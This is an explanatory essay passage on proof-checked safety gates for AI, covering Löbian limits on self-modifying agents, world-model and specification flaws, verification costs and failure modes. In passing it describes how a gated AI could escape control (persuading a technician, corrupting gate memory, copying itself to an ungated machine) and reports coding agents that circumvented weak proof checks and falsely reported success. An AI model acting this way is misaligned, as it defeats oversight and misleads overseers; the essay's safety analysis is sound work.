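**A program with a fixed invariant.** Suppose the planner uses a neural network or a search of any power to pick a target position *y*, and its last instruction replaces *y* with the smaller of *y* and 60. The result is never greater than 60, so if the arm starts below 60, it will stay at or below 60 whatever target the planner picks. This proof covers movements that nobody has foreseen, and it doesn't need the soundness schema.

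The participant also asked whether the module would reject a change as minor as a faster sorting routine. It need not, because the old argument still holds if the new routine leaves the last instruction alone. The AI could even replace the entire search and reuse the same argument. Steinhardt had this kind of improvement in mind, and it can improve the AI considerably. The drawback is that the arm can never fetch sugar that is at 65, even though fetching it would be safe.

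A planner that acts on whatever it proves safe in T has no limit at 60. It can fetch the sugar once it has proved that the movement is safe, and it may find safe ways to work beyond 70, such as covering the button first. But the gate's only information about the planner's future movements is that each will have a safety proof in T. To establish that they will all be safe, the gate needs a proof that any movement T proves safe is in fact safe. As in the register example, T cannot prove this rule, because the rule also covers movements that are not safe.

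A gate that uses T therefore has to reject this planner, whether the gate is a subroutine of the AI or a separate machine. A gate that uses a stronger system, such as T plus the soundness schema for T, can accept the planner after a short proof. If a later planner uses that stronger system, the gate will need an even stronger one. The gate's location matters in practice because the owners of an outside gate can install a stronger system whenever they are convinced that it is sound, while a tiling agent must already have one when it builds its successor.

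A successor planner behind the same gate may use any method of reasoning, even a bad one, because it submits its movements to the gate one at a time. Before the planner starts running, the gate requires a proof only about how the planner connects to the arm and to the gate. That is an ordinary fact about programs and wiring, so the proof doesn't need the soundness schema. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggests nearly the same rule for tiling agents, and asks whether never being able to improve their basic logic would be too severe a drawback.

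The proof is possible because it shows only that the successor will stay behind the gate. To prove in T that the button will stay unpressed for as long as the successor runs, the gate's owners would naturally argue that every movement must pass the gate, that the gate passes only movements T proves safe, and that every movement is therefore safe. The last step needs the soundness schema again. The owners avoid this by deciding in advance that a successor is acceptable if it stays behind the gate. They can conclude for themselves that its movements are safe, because they already believed T was sound when they installed the gate.

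Fixing this rule removes the obstacle whether the gate is inside or outside the agent, since a designer could write the rule into a tiling agent too. An outside gate has the advantage that the agent building the successor can't change the rule.

The successor's safety now depends on all of its effects passing through the gate. The planner that never goes beyond 60 would still keep the arm away from the button if somebody disconnected the gate, because the limit is in its own code. The unrestricted successor has no such limit. If it writes a log, it could persuade a technician who reads the log to press the button. If it shares a computer with the gate, it might exploit a hardware fault to alter the gate's memory. If it has an unguarded network connection, it could start a copy of itself on a machine with no gate. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee that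 holds for any AI behind a checked interface, but it also assumes that every external effect passes through that interface.

Some harms involve no external effect. In the exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein mentioned that a distant descendant of today's AI, with whole solar systems of computing hardware, might run simulations containing beings who suffer. A gate that checks only commands to the outside world would miss this harm. To catch it, the gate would also have to check computations, and someone would have to define suffering in a way that a proof could use.

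### When the gate's rules can change

A gate's owners may want to change its rules, perhaps to let an AI use a better logic. Amin describes a controlled way to do this with a reflective tower, a stack of interpreters in which each level runs the program on the level below. The user's program is at level 0. It can propose changes to the rules by which level 1 runs it, which are ordinary data. A proposal may come from a person, a language model or a search procedure, and must include a proof. A gate between the levels admits the change only if Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

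In Amin's main example, a change must be a conservative extension, which means roughly that whatever worked before must still give the same result. The tower uses a notation in which the operation comes first, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) would ordinarily be an error, because 2 isn't an operation. One proposal treats a number in first position as an instruction to multiply, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate admits this change, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result, turning (+ 1 2) into 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects it.

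The guarantee holds after any number of changes. If the first change preserves all the original results, and the second preserves all the results that hold after the first, then the original results still hold after both. Each change comes with its own proof, just as each movement of the arm does, so the gate doesn't need to check later proofs in advance.

The tower also allows changes to a gate's policy, the rule that a change must satisfy. The policy for the gate between levels 0 and 1 is stored at level 1, and a proposer can change it only through the gate between levels 1 and 2. A proposer can change that second gate's policy through the gate above it.

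The Löbian obstacle can return here. Suppose a proposer wants the lower gate to accept conservative extensions whenever a new, faster checker has accepted their proofs. The upper gate then has to account for every proof the new checker might later accept. If its policy demands a proof that every change admitted this way will be a conservative extension, it requires a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. When the new checker uses a weaker logic than the upper gate, such a proof may be available. When both use the same logic, the upper gate needs the soundness schema for its own system. The proposer could instead prove that the old checker would accept some proof of everything the new one accepts, as users of the theorem prover Milawa do. The new checker can then be faster, but it can't establish anything new.

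Adding another gate above moves the difficulty up one level. Somewhere in the tower, people have to keep a policy fixed or accept a change to it for reasons other than a proof. Amin has an independent kernel check the proofs, which keeps one component out of the proposer's reach. The proposer can change what the gates require a proof of, but not what counts as a proof. The kernel is a fixed meta level, but it allows much more change beneath it than an ordinary gate does.

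Amin lists the proof theory of iterated reflection as an open question, and cites a 1962 study by the logician Solomon Feferman of sequences of formal systems that grow by repeatedly adding soundness statements, much like the chain T₀, T₁, T₂. Another open question is whether some systems and gates cannot work together under any policy.

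## What a valid proof of safety leaves out

An accident can still happen after a proof of safety passes every check. If the proof about the water tank is valid and the checker is sound, the tank in the world model stays between the limits in the safety specification. That guarantee applies to the real tank only if the model is accurate, and it protects people only if those limits are the right ones.

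Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies two critiques as the most substantive: Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Both focus on the world model.

### Physics, biology and missing data

Dickson first objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof didn't cover the landing itself, and a short circuit could still have stopped the software. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk on a Mars mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so perfect software would lower the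 failure rate only to about 40 percent.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson considered this impossible with present science. Despite heavy investment, the world models in driverless cars are still rough approximations, and the cars don't come with a proof that they will not crash.

Proving safety is even harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesizers to operate only with a proof of safety. In Dickson's view, the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting conditions. Google scientists spent years mapping about one-millionth of a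 human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving DNA safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

In the comments on Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but argued that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. Proofs also don't always need a simulation. One of his examples is a weight on an ideal spring. If the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per meter and someone pulls the weight 0.1 meters from its resting point and lets go, the stored energy is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules. The weight would need more energy to get farther than 0.1 meters from its resting point, and energy is conserved, so it never will, however long it swings. Imperfect data only loosens the limit. If the pull could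 have been anything up to 0.11 meters, the limit is 0.11 meters.

Another participant doubted that anyone would find such a neat law for a brain-sized neural network. Omohundro accepted that the behavior of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that such systems stay within constraints. But even for the spring, a proof must also assume that nobody kicks the weight.

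Omohundro and his critics also argued about whether known physics covers everything in ordinary life. The answer makes little practical difference, because nobody can calculate what a virus will do from the equations of particle physics. Engineers use approximations suited to each material or device, often fitted to experiments, and a proof is only as reliable as the approximations it uses.

On DNA, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would keep a list of safe sequences, and a gate would stop the synthesizer from making anything else. This requires no model of the human body, but a laboratory with a new vaccine would have to wait for the board to judge the vaccine without a proof. Dickson's objection does apply fully to an automatic test that Dalrymple and colleagues give as an example, in which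 an AI system verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

Dickson also pointed out that a proof might describe a different machine from the one in use. A buyer can check a proof about a synthesizer, but can't easily confirm that the actual machine has the same circuits and no hidden backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They suggest building systems from simple parts whose designs guarantee that tampering will show.

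Even a model of computer arithmetic can be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds warns against proofs that treat the numbers in a neural network as real numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit of the sum. A proof that used real numbers would show that a counter going up by 1 keeps rising, but the actual counter would stop at 16,777,216.

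### Everyone relies on assumptions

Hatfield-Dodds's main complaint is that guaranteed safe AI only replaces one problem with another, since developers now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. The tank's model, for instance, contains the assumption that people lower the level by 1 to 4 centimeters a minute. A plumber who has seen it drop 7 centimeters in a minute can read that assumption and object. A neural network trained on past readings might depend on the same assumption without anyone being able to find it.

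Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method. This is less convincing, because a driver can rely on brakes that have worked 10,000 times without having a formula for friction. The driver assumes that tomorrow's roads will be like yesterday's, which may be true even if nobody could write an accurate model of a road. This kind of assumption is weakest when an AI system does something new, which is one reason they distrust testing, but a model based on past observations is also least reliable then.

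They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be good at predicting the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might not be in a form that people can audit. An attacker also has to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

Martinez Suñe pointed out that the specification can allow a small probability of harm, correcting Dickson's assumption that supporters of the approach were promising a failure rate of zero. That probability covers only the risks in the model and does not include the chance that the model is wrong.

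### How a small chance of error grows

This extra risk is one reason why Dalrymple and colleagues suggest short releases. With a chance of at most *e* of a modeling error at each step, their guarantee over *n* steps falls to

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

The system has a probability of at least 1 − *e* of completing the first step without a modeling error. It must then do the same at each later step, and the probabilities multiply.

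| Chance of a modeling error per step (*e*) | Guarantee over 1,000 steps | Guarantee over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 37% |

When *e* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *e* × *n*. If this product is 1, as it is in two of the four cases, the guarantee is about 37 percent. The true probability of safety may be higher, because a modeling error doesn't always cause harm.

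The proof gives certainty about the model, but it doesn't supply the value of *e*, so confidence in the real tank depends on an estimate of it. To be 95 percent confident from observation alone that *e* is at most one in a million, the tank's operators would have to watch about 3 million steps without seeing an error. At one step a minute, this would take nearly six years. Dickson had complained that results about physical systems are always estimates, and he was right about that.

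A more capable controller can also invalidate an old estimate of *e*. Suppose the tank's model leaves out a valve that breaks if the pump switches on and off every minute. The present controller hardly ever does this, so the model seems accurate to one error in a million steps. A better controller discovers that rapid switching saves electricity, and the model predicts no harm from it, so the controller switches the pump all day and the valve soon breaks. *e* is now far higher, even though the tank and the model are the same.

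A run-time monitor is still useful alongside a valid proof, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and a monitor can sometimes detect that the model no longer is. This answers a critic who, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

### People and other AI systems in the model

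A proof can avoid predicting the exact moves of the AI system it covers, but the effects of those moves often depend on people and other AI systems, so the world model has to describe those people and systems too. Vinge's principle applies to any of these other systems that are more capable than the people who build the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

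Their answer is to allow for a set of possible human behaviors instead of predicting one, as the tank's model does. It is hard to choose how large that set should be. Suppose the model's builders allow for everything the households could physically do, which is to draw anything from 0 to 10 centimeters a minute. The pump can add at most 6. If the households draw 10 every minute, even a full tank will fall below the lower limit within 16 minutes, whatever the controller does. Because the model allows everybody to leave their taps running for that long, no controller can have a certificate, even one that would work perfectly for decades.

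The builders could add a rule that people never draw more than 40 centimeters in any ten minutes. In the worst case, people draw 10 centimeters a minute for four minutes while the pump puts back 24, so the level falls by 16. A controller that pumps as fast as the upper limit allows is then provably safe from any starting level between 36 and 80. But the proof depends on the new rule about people. Even if years of meter readings supported that rule, it would fail if a rumor led everyone to fill their bathtubs at once.

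Proofs of safety against hostile AI systems also depend on which attacks they model. Omohundro proposes proofs that cover a whole class of adversaries. If an attacker can only send data through a program's intended channels, a proof about the program can cover every message the attacker might send, however clever. The proof also needs a physical model of the device if the attacker can tamper with the hardware, and a model of how the staff behave if the attacker can talk to them.

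An AI system's own messages to people are the hardest case. Suppose the tank's controller can write to an operator whose key overrides the gate. No message is provably safe if the set of operator behaviors includes turning the key at the wrong moment. If the set includes only what the operator's manual prescribes, every message is provably safe, even one that would persuade the operator to turn the key. A useful set would fall between these two, and defining it would require reliable knowledge of what different messages persuade people to do. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

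ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* expresses the belief that people will eventually be able to build auditable models that capture the "social affordances" human flourishing depends on. Until then, designers can avoid much of the problem by restricting the AI's outputs. A controller that can output only a pump setting from 0 to 6 has little chance to persuade anyone, but an AI adviser limited to such a number would be useless.

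### A flawed specification and a strong search

A perfect world model doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses a specification that the AI model GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements that two lists share. It has two requirements:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- No element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers had labeled this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right result is [2, 3], but [2] and an empty list also meet both requirements. A program that always returns an empty list would therefore have a valid proof of correctness for every input. The specification should also have required that every shared element be in the result.

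A human programmer would probably write the intended program anyway, but an AI system that searches for the fastest program with a proof is much more likely to submit the one that returns an empty list. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgment in normal situations and fail when a system optimizes against it, so a loose specification becomes more dangerous as provers improve. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if it applies to a system that is good at planning.

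Errors of this kind occur in real verified software. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), an earlier tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which allowed an incorrect program to pass verification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software written by AI coding agents in which a routine for the encryption method FrodoKEM packed two bits of a message into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. All the proofs passed, and only test cases with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

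Safety is harder to specify when the harm happens outside the program. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's post, who supported proof-carrying code, gave the example of a program that exchanges data with other computers. Its author can prove that it behaves as intended, but would need to know about every system it might contact to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

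### Testing what a specification means

Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user wants into statements that a machine can check. Only the user can say for certain whether such a statement is right, but tests can reveal many mistakes. Lahiri recommends checking that a specification accepts correct results and rejects altered ones. The two versions compare as follows for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

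| Result | Original specification | With the missing requirement |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | Accepted | Accepted |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejected | Rejected |

The original catches two of the four wrong results, and the corrected version catches all four. Both would also accept [3, 2]. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the user cares about the order, and no automatic test can determine that.

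A system called TiCoder therefore generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and prompts the user to say which results are right. For example, the question might be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder drops the candidates that keep duplicates. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it.

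Other tools look for gaps before anyone relies on the specification. *DafnyCert* makes small changes to a program, keeps the altered versions that still pass verification, and runs them to see whether they behave differently from the original. If they do, the specification is too loose. This method would not flag a specification that required an exact but wrong number of bits, because such a specification is strict. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) presents a tool that splits a request into small requirements and tests the specification against them. For "find the most frequent element", one requirement would specify what happens when two elements tie.

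Developers could also compare an AI-written specification with one written by an expert. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that this brings back the original difficulty, because the expert's version takes a lot of work to write and may also contain mistakes. Asking another AI model to judge the specification is easier but less reliable. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which running specifications on examples caught errors that AI judges had missed.

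These tests work best when people already know the right answers, such as which elements two short lists share. Engineers can give many examples of good and bad outcomes for a power grid, but a highly capable controller may find a strategy unlike any of their examples. Tests are therefore least likely to catch the specification errors that such a controller would exploit.

### Knowing which theorem to ask for

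People could avoid most of these risks by giving an AI system almost no influence on the world. For example, a sealed system could receive a mathematical statement and send any proof it finds to a checker that reports only "valid" or "not valid". The owners would then destroy the proof without reading it. The AI would have hardly any way to mislead or persuade anyone, but it could help only people who already know which theorem they need.

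Mathematicians had thousands of well-known problems ready for OpenAI's model, but nobody has a similar list of theorems that would make advanced AI safe. Much of the research is working out what such a theorem should state. If the AI proposes the theorem as well as proving it, its choice of definitions can influence people, and they might miss a flaw, as the expert reviewers of the list specification did.

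Some researchers are more hopeful that people can judge such proposals. Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, including in AI alignment research. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the speaker is especially optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and hopes it will then help automate more conceptual research. Choosing the right safety theorem is largely conceptual, so a proof checker gives little direct help with it.

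### Yudkowsky's argument about decisive plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people cannot check the AI outputs that matter most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he considers "pivotal" acts, meaning actions decisive enough to save the world from dangerous AI. His argument has three main steps:

1. If people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it now.
2. An AI system's plan for a pivotal act must therefore use facts about the world that people don't know.
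3. People then can't work out all the plan's consequences, so they can't check that it is safe before using it.

Proof checking might let people confirm that a plan has one important property without understanding the rest of it, just as they can check that a chess program's moves are legal.

The second step also leaves out plans that people can't carry out because they lack proofs, even though they have all the relevant facts about the world. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries concerned code that people already had. An AI system might similarly make the world's critical software much more secure, and people could check the proofs. But this might not be decisive. When Omohundro described his plan to protect infrastructure with proofs, another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a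 huge problem.

Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger when a plan depends on unknown facts about the physical world or the human mind. He compares such a plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine uses physical laws they don't know.

A proof checker wouldn't have helped them at first, because their world model would have lacked the laws needed to prove that the room would get cooler. If the designer had told them that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, they could have tested this by wetting their hands and blowing on them. They could then have added the law to their model and checked a proof that the machine cools a room. People can learn new facts from a more capable AI in this way, as long as they can test each fact safely on a small scale.

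A proof of safety covers only the facts included in its model. In the twentieth century, many refrigerators and air conditioners contained gases that were harmless to the people in the room but were later found to damage the ozone layer. A proof that such a machine was safe could have been valid at every step and still missed this damage, because its model did not include the ozone layer.

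## When no proof can be found: limits, costs and trust by expectation

A gate can also fail by blocking a harmless output. The output may lack a certificate because none exists in the gate's proof system, because the prover can't find one in time, or because the search would take more resources than the output is worth. Stronger axioms can allow a certificate where none existed, and they make some proofs much shorter, but they don't guarantee that the prover will find a proof in time or with acceptable resources.

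### Safe programs without a proof

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case whether a given program has it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, distinguish such properties, like whether a program always finishes, from facts about a program's text, like whether it contains a "while" loop.

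Safety usually concerns how a controller behaves, and no program can always determine that in advance. Suppose a program could always tell whether a controller will ever send the robotic arm past the 70 cm mark, the only region from which it can press the button. For any program P that has nothing to do with the arm, we could write a controller that runs P and, if P finishes, slides the arm to 80 cm. This controller is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the supposed program could tell whether any program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

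Any proof system that proves only true statements about safety leaves some safe controllers without a proof. If every safe controller had a proof, we could run a controller with a simulated arm and meanwhile check every possible text, one after another, for a proof that the controller is safe. Eventually either the arm would pass 70 or a proof would turn up, so for every controller we could decide whether it was safe, which Rice's theorem rules out.

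Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a gate that may reject safe programs, because it concerns checkers that must classify every program correctly. A gate could approve only planners whose last instruction limits the arm to 60. It would never approve a dangerous planner, but it would reject many safe ones. If its planner is rejected, an AI system can write a different one that does the same job and passes, just as an engineer can choose a program with its proof in mind.

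### A limit that depends on complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a limit that would apply even to checking single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

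Hasan writes each case as a text *x* that contains an input, the AI system's output and the policy the output must follow. P(*x*) means that the output complies, and K(*x*) is the complexity of the text. The verifier is a proof system that proves only true statements, and a program can list its proofs. Hasan also assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant cases make up at least a fixed positive fraction of all texts of that length. Some compliant cases must then be very complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

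The theorem is that, for every large enough *n*, the system can't prove any statement of the form "P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*". Suppose *n* is 1,000,000, and a program of 10,000 bits searches the system's proofs for a statement of this form and prints the *x* in the first one it finds. If it found one, the complexity of *x* would be at most 10,000, because the program prints *x*. But the system proves only true statements, so the complexity would also have to be over 1,000,000, which is impossible.

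This argument is correct and adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. However, it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity, because a gate doesn't need to prove that a case is complex. Suppose the policy is that a car's steering angle must stay between −30 and 30 degrees, the input is a camera image containing a million random bits, and the output is 10. The case is extremely complex, but its certificate needs only one line, stating that 10 lies between −30 and 30. Every compliant case under this policy has an equally simple certificate.

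Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on one verifier for everything. This would not help if the claimed limit did apply to compliance, because the attached proof would have to be in the same system.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, and trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. They call it human-level if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

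Suppose the system judges whether programs always finish. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, that takes as input another program and a record of the system's work on it. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "always finishes", G runs the other program on the same input G received and returns a different result, such as that program's output plus 1. Otherwise G stops immediately.

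If the system is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs only programs that always finish. But the system can't give that verdict about G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of the verdict, and G's result would have to equal that same result plus 1, which is impossible. The system therefore has to abstain, though people who trust its accuracy can conclude that G always finishes.

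These people can approve G when the system cannot because they assume that the system is accurate. A second program with the same assumption could also approve G, although Panigrahy and Sharan point out that someone could then construct a new G for that program. The same happens in the chain T₀, T₁, T₂, where each system can approve things the one before it could not. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people have an insight that machines lack.

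A gate that may refuse programs has to reject G, but this loses very little because practical tasks such as booking a hotel or balancing a power grid don't require G. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, and they accept that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. They also speculate that programs that call on the AI system judging them may not be far-fetched once such systems have general abilities.

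### Proofs that come too late

Asking only what a program will do within a set time doesn't remove the difficulty. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any number of steps, there is a program that an accurate system can't judge unless it runs for nearly that many steps. Anyone who assumes the system is accurate has a short proof that this program will still be running when the limit is reached. If the limit is a trillion steps, the system needs almost as many steps to judge the program as it would take to run it.

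For more ordinary statements, whether a proof is found in time depends heavily on the prover. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested this on Iris, a framework for proving facts about programs that share memory. They deleted the human-written proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its core and had a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, write new ones. The agent had no internet access and could not look up the old proofs.

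Opus 4.7 proved every lemma, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. One lemma needed 28 of the 30 retries allowed. On a sample of 40 lemmas with short proofs, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also proved them all, but took about seven times as long. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often ran out of retries on lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines, which Opus 4.7 proved. A gate using Kimi would have refused those lemmas even though proofs existed.

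Kan and colleagues knew in advance that the 4,257 lemmas were provable, because experts had already proved them. But a safety claim about a new controller may be false, and thirty failed attempts to prove it aren't enough to tell whether the claim is false or the prover is too weak.

The Iris proofs took 321 seconds on average, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. That is fast enough when there are weeks to check a controller before release, but too slow for a gate that must approve each command to a power grid within seconds, unless most of the proof is ready beforehand.

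### What verified software cost

Before AI systems could write long proofs, the work involved was often the deciding reason for doing without one. The standard example is the seL4 operating system kernel. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009 and that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

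Published figures for seL4 vary because they count different things. About 11 of the 20 person-years went into proofs about seL4 itself, and the other nine into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. It also notes that the proof covered 7,500 lines of code, excluding the code that starts the machine.

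Changing verified software also takes extra work. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of seL4's code, but it broke assumptions used in many parts of the proof. Repairing the proof took about a person-year.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tested whether this expense made systems more secure. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight after six weeks of work with full access to its source code. The HACMS teams then rebuilt most of its software with formal methods, and the attackers spent another six weeks on it without finding a way in.

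For the next, harder test, engineers put seL4 on the quadcopter and on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, and used it to separate the flight-critical software from an unverified Linux system that processed camera images. They gave the attackers full control of the Linux side. During one flight the attackers destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

This design also saved money, because the teams only had to prove that the camera software could not interfere with the rest of the system. Later they added a small verified monitor that overrides all other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The tests excluded physical access and assumed correct hardware, and six weeks without a break-in doesn't show that none was possible.

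### What AI has changed

Fisher and colleagues advised engineers not to verify existing code, because writing a program and its proof together is much easier. In October 2026, Claude's proofs about 123 existing libraries showed that this advice is no longer a reliable guide to what is practical. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, Smith (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, 900 times that of the 2009 seL4 proof. Some of that length may be unnecessary. When Kan and colleagues compared a human proof with the agent's first version, they found that the agent had proved several routine cases one by one, while the human had closed them all with a single command.

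Time savings are easier to interpret. According to Lean, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that prevents unsafe uses of memory. The work took 27 working days, roughly four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI, though Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. The coding agents that wrote the FrodoKEM encryption routine, with its undetected error, needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision than comparable verification by hand.

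*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to have AI prove seL4 today. The current version involves about 70,000 goals, and the project's history contains about 140,000. At $12.60 per goal, the average cost reported for another AI prover on its benchmarks, the total would be between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. If a human expert costs $150,000 a year, the 20 person-years spent on the original proof would come to $3 million.

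This comparison probably understates the cost of using AI. The price comes from a prover that solved only 54 percent of the problems on one mathematics benchmark, and Xu and colleagues warn that verifying programs may cost considerably more. Their estimate also covers only proving goals that somebody has already stated, while much of the labor on seL4 went into finding and proving invariants, the facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. But prices are falling. Xu and colleagues' own agent lets the AI model edit a proof as a tree of steps instead of lines of text. On problems that both agents solved, a competing agent from Amazon cost 2.3 to 4.7 times as much.

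As proofs become easier to produce, the other steps in verification take up a larger share of the work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal models and received 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome this but note that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the slowest part is now choosing the specification, the model and its assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification services, but Ammann reached much the same conclusion while planning ARIA's program.

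### What the gate does when no proof arrives

A gate that receives no valid proof should withhold the output and leave a fallback in control. It can also help the prover try again. Kan and colleagues' system returns a rejected proof with the line that failed, the error message and whatever remained to be proved. After 300 seconds on a single step, the system stops that step and reports where the proof got stuck. If 30 retries fail, it records the lemma as unproved and moves on.

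Repeated refusals also give a prover a reason to cheat. Coq, the proof assistant that checked most of these proofs, has a command that accepts a lemma without proof so that users can return to it later. A prover could also add an axiom that assumes the goal, or replace the lemma with an easier one. Kan and colleagues' system blocks all three tricks. Such safeguards are necessary because the FrodoKEM agents tried to get around weak checks and then reported success.

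If the prover still can't find a proof, it can seek approval for something more limited. For example, a planner that can't prove it will always keep the arm away from the button can submit one movement at a time or accept the limit at 60. The gate's owners can also allow more time or install stronger axioms. They might let a person approve the output, but then its safety depends on that person's judgment.

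People are less likely to keep using a gate that often refuses safe commands. Suppose a controller sends 1,000 commands a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A gate blocks all 10, but it also blocks 198 safe commands because its prover fails on 20 percent of them. Only about one refusal in 21 concerns a dangerous command. Operators who notice this will start to override refusals without looking at them, and will sooner or later let a dangerous command through. If the prover failed on only 1 percent of safe commands, about half the refusals would concern dangerous ones. A better prover can therefore keep people from switching the checker off, even though it doesn't make the checker more reliable.

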